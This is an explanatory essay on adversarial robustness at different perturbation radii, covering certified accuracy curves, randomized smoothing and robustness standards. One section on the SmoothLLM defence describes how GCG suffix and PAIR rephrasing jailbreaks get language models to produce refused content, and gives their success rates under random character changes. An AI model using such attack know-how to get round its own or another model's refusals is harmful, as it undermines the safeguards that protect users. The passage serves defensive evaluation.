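With graded corruptions such as noise or fog, average error probably rises with severity in most cases, because the corruption destroys more of the image. But a rising average doesn't mean that every image gets harder. Suppose a classifier gets 20 of 100 images wrong at level 3 and 30 wrong at level 5. The 20 images that fail at level 3 might all fail at level 5 too, or they might all pass, in which case testing only at level 5 would miss every one of them. To find out which images fail at both levels, testers have to record results for each image and, for random noise, scale the same noise pattern up and down instead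 of drawing a new one at each level.

### An assumption about size in a language-model defence

SmoothLLM, which defends chatbots against jailbreaks, includes an explicit assumption about the size of a change. Jailbreaks are prompts that get a language model to produce content it would normally refuse. One attack, GCG, adds a string of characters called a suffix to a harmful request and uses gradients to choose the characters. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found in *SmoothLLM* that randomly changing 10 per cent of a suffix's characters reduced the attack's success rate to below 1 per cent for some kinds of change.

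SmoothLLM makes several copies of the prompt, randomly changes a percentage of the characters in each, and runs the model on all of them. It then takes a vote on whether the responses are jailbroken and returns one that agrees with the majority. The defender makes this perturbation, so a larger one is meant to be safer.

To calculate how often the defence works, Robey and colleagues make what they call a simplifying assumption, that a suffix is k-unstable. This means that the attack fails if and only if at least k characters of the suffix differ from the original. The assumption covers every suffix with k or more changed characters, but their data come from random changes to 5, 10, 15 and 20 per cent of the characters.

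Taken literally, the assumption is easy to refute with two working suffixes of the same length for the same request that differ in at least k positions. Replacing the first suffix with the second changes at least k positions and the attack still works, so the first suffix is not k-unstable. This matters less for the defence than it seems, because random changes would almost never turn one working suffix into another. But the certificate needs an assumption about random changes instead of all changes.

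Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, call a suffix (k, ε)-unstable if the attack succeeds with probability at most ε among the defence's random changes that alter at least k of the suffix's characters. Here ε is a probability, not a radius. Setting ε to zero recovers the rule that the attack always fails after a random change to k or more characters. The definition averages over all sizes from k upwards, so the attack could succeed with probability above ε at one of those sizes if it succeeds less often at others.

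They measured attack success on two open models with 7 billion parameters, Llama2 and Vicuna, using 500 harmful requests. Success fell quickly with the first few changed characters and then levelled off above zero. They fitted a curve of the form ae⁻ᵇᵏ + c to each set of results, where c is the success rate that remains however many characters change. For GCG on Llama2, their fitted curves give these success rates:

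| Characters changed in the suffix | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate random characters | 30.5% | 5.8% | 2.0% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| One continuous block | 20.8% | 13.7% | 9.6% | 6.0% | 4.3% |

If an organisation accepts that 5 per cent of attacks that change separate characters will still succeed, the curve gives k = 6. The curves fit well, but a formula of this shape always falls as k grows, so it would hide any size at which the attack became more successful again. Testing for monotonicity therefore requires the raw rates.

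The rates are also averages over many prompts, so they can hide differences between suffixes. If each changed copy of a prompt independently stops the attack with probability 0.95, a vote of ten copies fails about 3 times in a million. But the same average failure rate of 5 per cent could arise if one suffix in twenty survives nearly every change, and the vote would fail on that suffix however many copies it used. The certificate therefore requires an estimate of ε for the specific suffix, which an average over a validation set doesn't provide.

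PAIR is an attack that uses a second language model to rephrase the harmful request. As more characters were changed, its success rate fell more slowly than GCG's and levelled off higher, probably because a few wrong letters seldom change what a sentence means. Kumarappan and Mehrotra say that the fitted numbers may not hold for other models and attacks, so anyone who uses the defence has to measure them again.

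### What the standards ask for

The international standards organisations ISO and IEC are developing a series of documents on the robustness of neural networks. They published the part on formal methods, ISO/IEC 24029-2, in August 2023. According to ISO/IEC (2023), statistical analysis can demonstrate that a system keeps its performance under varying conditions, but proof requires formal analysis.

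The standard defines a domain as the set of possible inputs to a network, described by attributes of the environment. It gives the example of a face detector that works best when the camera is level with the face and gets worse as the view moves more than 30 degrees above or 20 degrees below. The standard presents this decline as a fact about the detector, but a tester would have to confirm it at the angles in between.

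The next part, on statistical methods, is a draft from December 2025 and may still change. In it, ISO/IEC (2025) recommends that developers describe and justify the type, variability and intensity of the perturbations that the system should withstand. Developers must also set thresholds, cover as much of the intended domain as possible, and compare the robustness in each part of the domain with the threshold for that part. They must test meaningful combinations of perturbations and, where possible, each perturbation separately.

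The draft lets testers divide the domain into regions if they can justify the division. If they divide it by intensity, a good result at the highest intensity can't replace a missing result at a lower one, because each region has its own threshold. A single threshold for all intensities would give less protection, since many passes at one intensity could offset failures at another.

### Testing the sizes in between

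When a sound verifier can certify the largest size of interest, no smaller size needs a separate test. Otherwise, the evidence above suggests a design along these lines:

1. Write down the perturbations as a range, such as "rotation by up to 30 degrees", and choose a series of sizes from very small to the maximum.
2. At each size, run an attack that searches the whole ball. Iterative attacks usually take shorter steps at smaller budgets, so they examine the area near the original input more closely.
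3. Run an attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation, and also test several points on the line between the original input and each full-size perturbation.
4. For random tests, choose the size first and then the direction. If the size is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to ε, 90 per cent of the samples lie within 90 per cent of the radius, whatever the number of inputs.
5. Keep the results for each image at each size, and investigate any budget at which the raw success rate falls.

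*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) supports testing at many perturbation sizes. It compares 15 attacks on 16 defended models by plotting accuracy against perturbation size, because results at a few sizes may not fully show how a model behaves.

Testing every size takes more work than proving robustness at some of them. In the Airbus study, a proof of robustness at one noise level could also cover several smaller levels, but a failed attack doesn't prove robustness at any of them.

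If random tests of 10,000 samples at each of ten sizes produce no failures, we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the failure probability is below about 0.05 per cent at all ten sizes. This guarantee applies only to perturbations drawn the same way as in the tests, and an attacker won't draw them at random.

For a perturbation with a single parameter, a series of tests can certify robustness if there is a proven limit on how fast the margin changes. Suppose the margin changes by at most 0.4 per degree of rotation, and tests at every second degree from 0 to 30 all find a margin of at least 0.5. Every angle in this range is within one degree of a tested angle, so the margin is at least 0.1 everywhere, and the 16 tests prove robustness for all rotations up to 30 degrees. This approach is infeasible for an ℓ∞ ball around an MNIST digit, where testing every combination of just two values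 per pixel would take 2⁷⁸⁴ tests, or about 10²³⁶.

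## Is a model certified at a large radius better at small radii than another model?

A model certified at a large radius is not always better at small radii than another model. The subset proof shows that a single model's certified accuracy can't rise as the radius grows, but it doesn't limit how many images a different model certifies at a smaller radius.

### Ten images and two models

Suppose model A classifies five of ten test images correctly, each with a certified radius of 1, and gets the other five wrong. Model B classifies all ten correctly, each with a certified radius of 0.3, but a slightly larger perturbation can change the predicted label of any of them.

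| Radius | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy of A | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Certified accuracy of B | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Model A does better than model B at radius 1 but worse at radius 0.3, because of the five images that A misclassifies even when they are unperturbed.

Which model is better depends on how often attacks happen. If attackers make changes of size 1 to a fraction q of the images, A still gets half of all images right, while B may get only a fraction 1 − q of them right. A is the safer choice only if attackers alter more than half of the images.

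If model A's certified accuracy at a large radius is higher than model B's accuracy on unaltered images, A also has higher certified accuracy than B at every smaller radius. This is because A's certified accuracy cannot fall as the radius shrinks, and B's cannot exceed its accuracy on unaltered images. For example, if A certifies 80 per cent of images at radius 1 and B classifies only 75 per cent of unaltered images correctly, A leads at every radius from 0 to 1. Few real comparisons meet this condition, because accuracy on unaltered images is usually far higher than certified accuracy at a large radius.

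### Robustness curves

Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed plotting a model's error at every radius instead of reporting one number. The robustness curve of a classifier f is

r(ε) = P(some x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε has f(x′) ≠ y),

where y is the correct label of a randomly drawn input x. At ε = 0 this is the ordinary error rate. The curve never falls, and its height at ε is the share of inputs that the model gets wrong somewhere within that distance.

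They also define a margin curve, which compares f(x′) with f(x) instead of y. A classifier that gives every input the same label has a margin curve of zero everywhere, while its robustness curve is constant at its error rate.

Computing the exact curve is usually infeasible for a large network, but attacks give a lower bound and certificates give an upper bound. One model can therefore have higher certified accuracy than another because its verifier is better, even if it isn't more robust. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) argues that the curve should be the main tool for evaluating robustness, and estimates it with attacks that search for the smallest successful perturbation.

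Papers have often not reported results across a wide range of radii. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) looked at 22 papers from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve gave results for a single radius, and only five examined a wide range.

### How often can two curves cross?

Risse and colleagues prove that for any two finite sets of radii with no radius in common, there are data and two classifiers such that one has the lower error at every radius in the first set and the other has the lower error at every radius in the second.

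For example, suppose models C and D classify points on the number line, and each outputs "low" to the left of its threshold and "high" to the right. C's threshold is at −10 and D's is at 10. Four "low" inputs lie to the left of −10, two at a distance of 1.5 and two at 3.5. Three "high" inputs lie to the right of 10, one at a distance of 0.5 and two at 2.5. Both models classify all seven correctly. Each input is close to only one threshold, so a change of up to 4 can cause an error only in the model with that threshold.

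| Radius | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs on which C can be fooled | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Inputs on which D can be fooled | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| More robust model | C | D | C | D |

We can continue the pattern for as long as we like by adding inputs at larger distances, but the sets of radii must be finite. Neither curve ever falls, so one model can't lead at every rational radius while the other leads at every irrational one.

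Risse and colleagues also found crossings between trained networks. The table gives the accuracy of five small CIFAR-10 networks under projected gradient descent, in per cent:

| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 40 | 1 | 0 |
| Adversarial training | 62 | 32 | 8 |
| Wong and Kolter's certified training | 57 | 43 | 27 |
| Margin penalty with adversarial training | 58 | 37 | 16 |
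| Croce and Hein's penalty for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ | 46 | 26 | 9 |

Adversarial training is best at 1/255 and worst of the four robust methods at 8/255. Both rankings are based on attacks, so a stronger attack could change them.

Whether two curves cross can also depend on the norm. Göpfert and colleagues show that, for a linear classifier, switching norms multiplies every critical radius by the same factor. The factor depends on the classifier's weights. From ℓ2 to ℓ∞, it is 1 for weights (1, 0) and about 0.71 for weights (1, 1). Suppose a classifier with weights (1, 1) has ℓ2 critical radii of 0.5 and 1.0 on two images, and a second with weights (1, 0) has 0.6 and 0.8. The curves cross in ℓ2. In ℓ∞, the first classifier's radii shrink to 0.35 and 0.71 while the second's stay the same, so the second is at least as robust at every radius.

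### The trade-off in randomized smoothing

With randomized smoothing, the noise level σ determines which radii a model does well at. Cohen and colleagues trained and certified one CIFAR-10 model for each of four noise levels. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent:

| σ | r = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
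| 0.25 | 77 | 61 | 42 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 66 | 55 | 43 | 32 | 22 | 14 | 8 |
| 1.00 | 47 | 41 | 34 | 28 | 22 | 17 | 14 |

The model with σ = 1.00 is the best at radius 1.5 and the worst at radius 0, where it is 36 points behind the model with σ = 0.12. More noise hides more of the image, so the base classifier makes more mistakes. But the certified radius is proportional to σ, so the images it still classifies confidently get larger certificates.

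Some of the zeros occur instead because the number of votes limits the radius that can be certified. With 100,000 votes, the limit is about 3.8σ, which is 0.46 for σ = 0.12 and 0.95 for σ = 0.25. This limit does not explain the crossing between σ = 0.50 and σ = 1.00, since their limits are 1.9 and 3.8.

On ImageNet, the model with σ = 1.00 may lead the model with σ = 0.50 at radius 2.0 only because of how many noisy copies of each image were sampled. The σ = 0.50 model has the higher certified accuracy at radius 0 (57 per cent to 44) and at radius 1.5 (29 per cent to 26). At radius 2.0 it scores 0 per cent to 19, but with the number of copies used, 1.9 was the largest radius at which it could be certified. A unanimous vote of about 220,000 copies would be enough to certify it at 2.0, and it is unclear which model would then lead.

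The trade-off is milder for larger images. Cohen and colleagues prove that when an image's width and height are doubled, a smoothed classifier can use twice the noise, give the same answers and certify twice the radius. The classifier averages each 2 × 2 square of pixels, which halves the noise back to its original level.

Summary tables can hide the trade-off by giving only the result for the best σ at each radius. For ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues list certified accuracies of 49 per cent at radius 0.5, 37 per cent at 1.0 and 12 per cent at 3.0. None of their models achieves all three. The figures come from three separate models, whose accuracies on unaltered images are 67, 57 and 44 per cent respectively.

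Such figures can also appear in other papers' comparisons. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* includes a table for MNIST digits that lists Cohen's method at 83, 61, 43, 32, 22, 17 and 14 per cent. These are the highest figures in each column of the CIFAR-10 table above, so the row seems to combine results from four models and to use the wrong dataset.

### More recent figures

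*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports a much smaller loss of accuracy at small radii on CIFAR-10. Raising σ from 0.25 to 0.50 left certified accuracy at radius 0.75 unchanged at 44.3 per cent and raised it at radius 2.0 from 8.5 to 12.5 per cent. Under Cohen's formula, certifying radius 2.0 with σ = 0.25 would take about 10¹⁶ noisy samples, all classified the same way. The paper's certificate must therefore work differently, so its figures aren't comparable with those in Cohen's table.

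The best method also changes with the radius. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) describes an earlier method that had the best result on CIFAR-10 at radius 1.00 but was 3.1 points behind the best at 0.75. The paper's own training method then had the best result at both radii, so a new method can be the best at one radius without falling behind at the other.

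*CEAR* (2026) found a similar pattern when combining several models into one smoothed classifier. On MNIST, taking the geometric mean of the models' outputs worked best at small radii, but its advantage disappeared as the radius grew.

### Why training for a large radius can cost accuracy

A large radius can make useful information unusable. Göpfert and colleagues plot curves for an example by Tsipras and colleagues, in which a classifier must guess whether y is +1 or −1. One strong cue equals y most of the time and −y otherwise. Each of many weak cues averages only ηy, with noise of standard deviation 1.

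Suppose there are 100 weak cues with η = 0.3 and a strong cue that is right 90 per cent of the time. A classifier that averages the weak cues is right 99.9 per cent of the time, because averaging cancels most of the noise. But an attacker who shifts every cue by ε also shifts the average by ε. A classifier that uses only the strong cue keeps its answer for any ε below 1.

| ℓ∞ radius | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
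|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy using the weak cues | 99.9% | 97.7% | 84.1% | 50.0% | 15.9% |
| Accuracy using the strong cue | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The curves cross at about 0.17. Training for radius 0.3 favours the strong cue, which costs 10 points of accuracy on unaltered inputs.

Real images seem to contain weak cues too. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) found that networks trained only on such nonrobust features performed well above chance. Networks adversarially trained at 8/255 had slightly lower test accuracy than those trained at 4/255.

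Certified training can also restrict the network because it penalises the verifier's bound on the worst loss, not the true worst loss. In interval bound propagation, the ranges of possible activations widen at each layer in proportion to the absolute weights. Training can narrow these ranges by shrinking the weights, but this also limits what the network can compute. As an extreme example, Cohen and colleagues cite Wong and colleagues' remark that many weights in their certified networks became exactly zero.

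Recent methods therefore train on a weighted sum of two losses. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) explains that an attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss and interval bounds give an upper bound, so the sum can lie between them. The sum may underestimate the true worst-case loss, but the final certificates are still valid because a sound verifier checks the network after training.

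The paper's own method starts with an adversarially trained network, the teacher. A new network learns to give the same output on attacked images as the teacher gives on the unaltered ones, while the interval loss keeps the new network easy to verify. This raised certified accuracy by up to 5.4 points over a method that copies the teacher's internal features instead.

### Does a separate training radius for each image remove the crossing?

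If a large radius is too large for some images, training on them at a smaller one should help. Earlier adaptive methods chose the radius for each image by rules of thumb, such as stopping an attack early. Nurlanov and colleagues instead use the largest radius they can currently certify for each image.

The table compares this adaptive training with ordinary interval bound training on CIFAR-10. Each method can also include some ordinary loss on unaltered images, which raises accuracy on those images. The last column gives the average certified radius as a percentage of the 8.8/255 limit.

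| Method | Share of ordinary loss | Accuracy, unaltered | Certified at 8/255 | Average radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval training | 0 | 48.9% | 35.0% | 41.2% |
| Interval training | 0.8 | 62.8% | 23.7% | 40.7% |
| Adaptive training | 0 | 62.2% | 26.6% | 41.8% |
| Adaptive training | 0.25 | 64.6% | 24.4% | 41.2% |

Without the ordinary loss, adaptive training is 13 points better on unaltered images and 8 points worse at radius 8/255, so the ranking still reverses between the two. Nurlanov and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation. But adaptive training with a 0.25 share of ordinary loss beats interval training with a 0.8 share on both accuracy measures. On MNIST, adaptive training without ordinary loss was ahead on unaltered images and at radius 0.3, though by only 0.07 points at the latter.

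A much cruder rule, which uses radius zero for images the network misclassifies and the full radius for the rest, gives part of the benefit. It raised accuracy on unaltered images from 48.9 to 54.4 per cent and the average radius from 41.2 to 42.4 per cent, with no extra training time. Much of the problem therefore seems to come from training the network to be robust on images it can't yet classify.

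The four average radii in the table are within about one point of each other, although accuracy on unaltered images differs by up to 16 points. The average radius is the area under the certified accuracy curve, and very different curves can have the same area. In the ten-image example, A has the higher average radius, 0.5 compared with B's 0.3. Nurlanov and colleagues propose the square root of the product of accuracy and average radius, which is higher for B, at 0.55 compared with A's 0.50. Users can't determine from either number which model is better at the radius that matters to them.

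### When the true label changes inside the ball

A larger certified radius is not an advantage when the ball includes inputs whose true class is different, because a model that gives those inputs the same label is wrong. Researchers call this excessive invariance.

Suppose the true label changes at distance 0.5 from x in some direction. A model whose label also changes at 0.5 has a critical radius of 0.5 and makes no mistakes. A model certified at radius 1 is wrong about every input between 0.5 and 1 in that direction, yet it ranks higher in any comparison at radius 1. Its certificate is still useful at radius 0.3, because the true label hasn't changed there.

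Distances between images of different classes give some idea of how large a radius can be. If two such images are a distance d apart, their balls meet at radius d/2, and no classifier can be robust and correct on both from there on. Risse and colleagues measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance in samples from several datasets:

| Dataset | Smallest distance between classes | Half of it |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.88 | 0.44 |
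| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.27 | 0.135 |
| German traffic signs | 0.07 | 0.035 |

A trade-off between accuracy and robustness becomes unavoidable at half the distance between these images, although they put it at the full distance. For CIFAR-10, half the distance is about 34/255, over four times the usual 8/255, so overlapping balls around these images don't explain the accuracy that networks lose at 8/255.

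Half the smallest distance is only an upper limit on a sensible radius, because it ignores possible images that lie between the collected ones. For MNIST the balls meet at 0.44, but Tramèr and colleagues created such images at a radius of 0.4 by changing digits into ones that people read differently. This objection is much weaker for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where a change of 8 brightness steps seldom alters what a person sees.

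*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) also warns that requiring more stability than a task needs can cause wrong predictions. It replaces the norm with a threat function, which assigns a number to each perturbation of each input, so the same change can count as small for one image and large for another. The allowed perturbations are those whose number is at most ε. A smaller ε therefore allows a subset of the perturbations that a larger ε allows, and the subset proof still applies.
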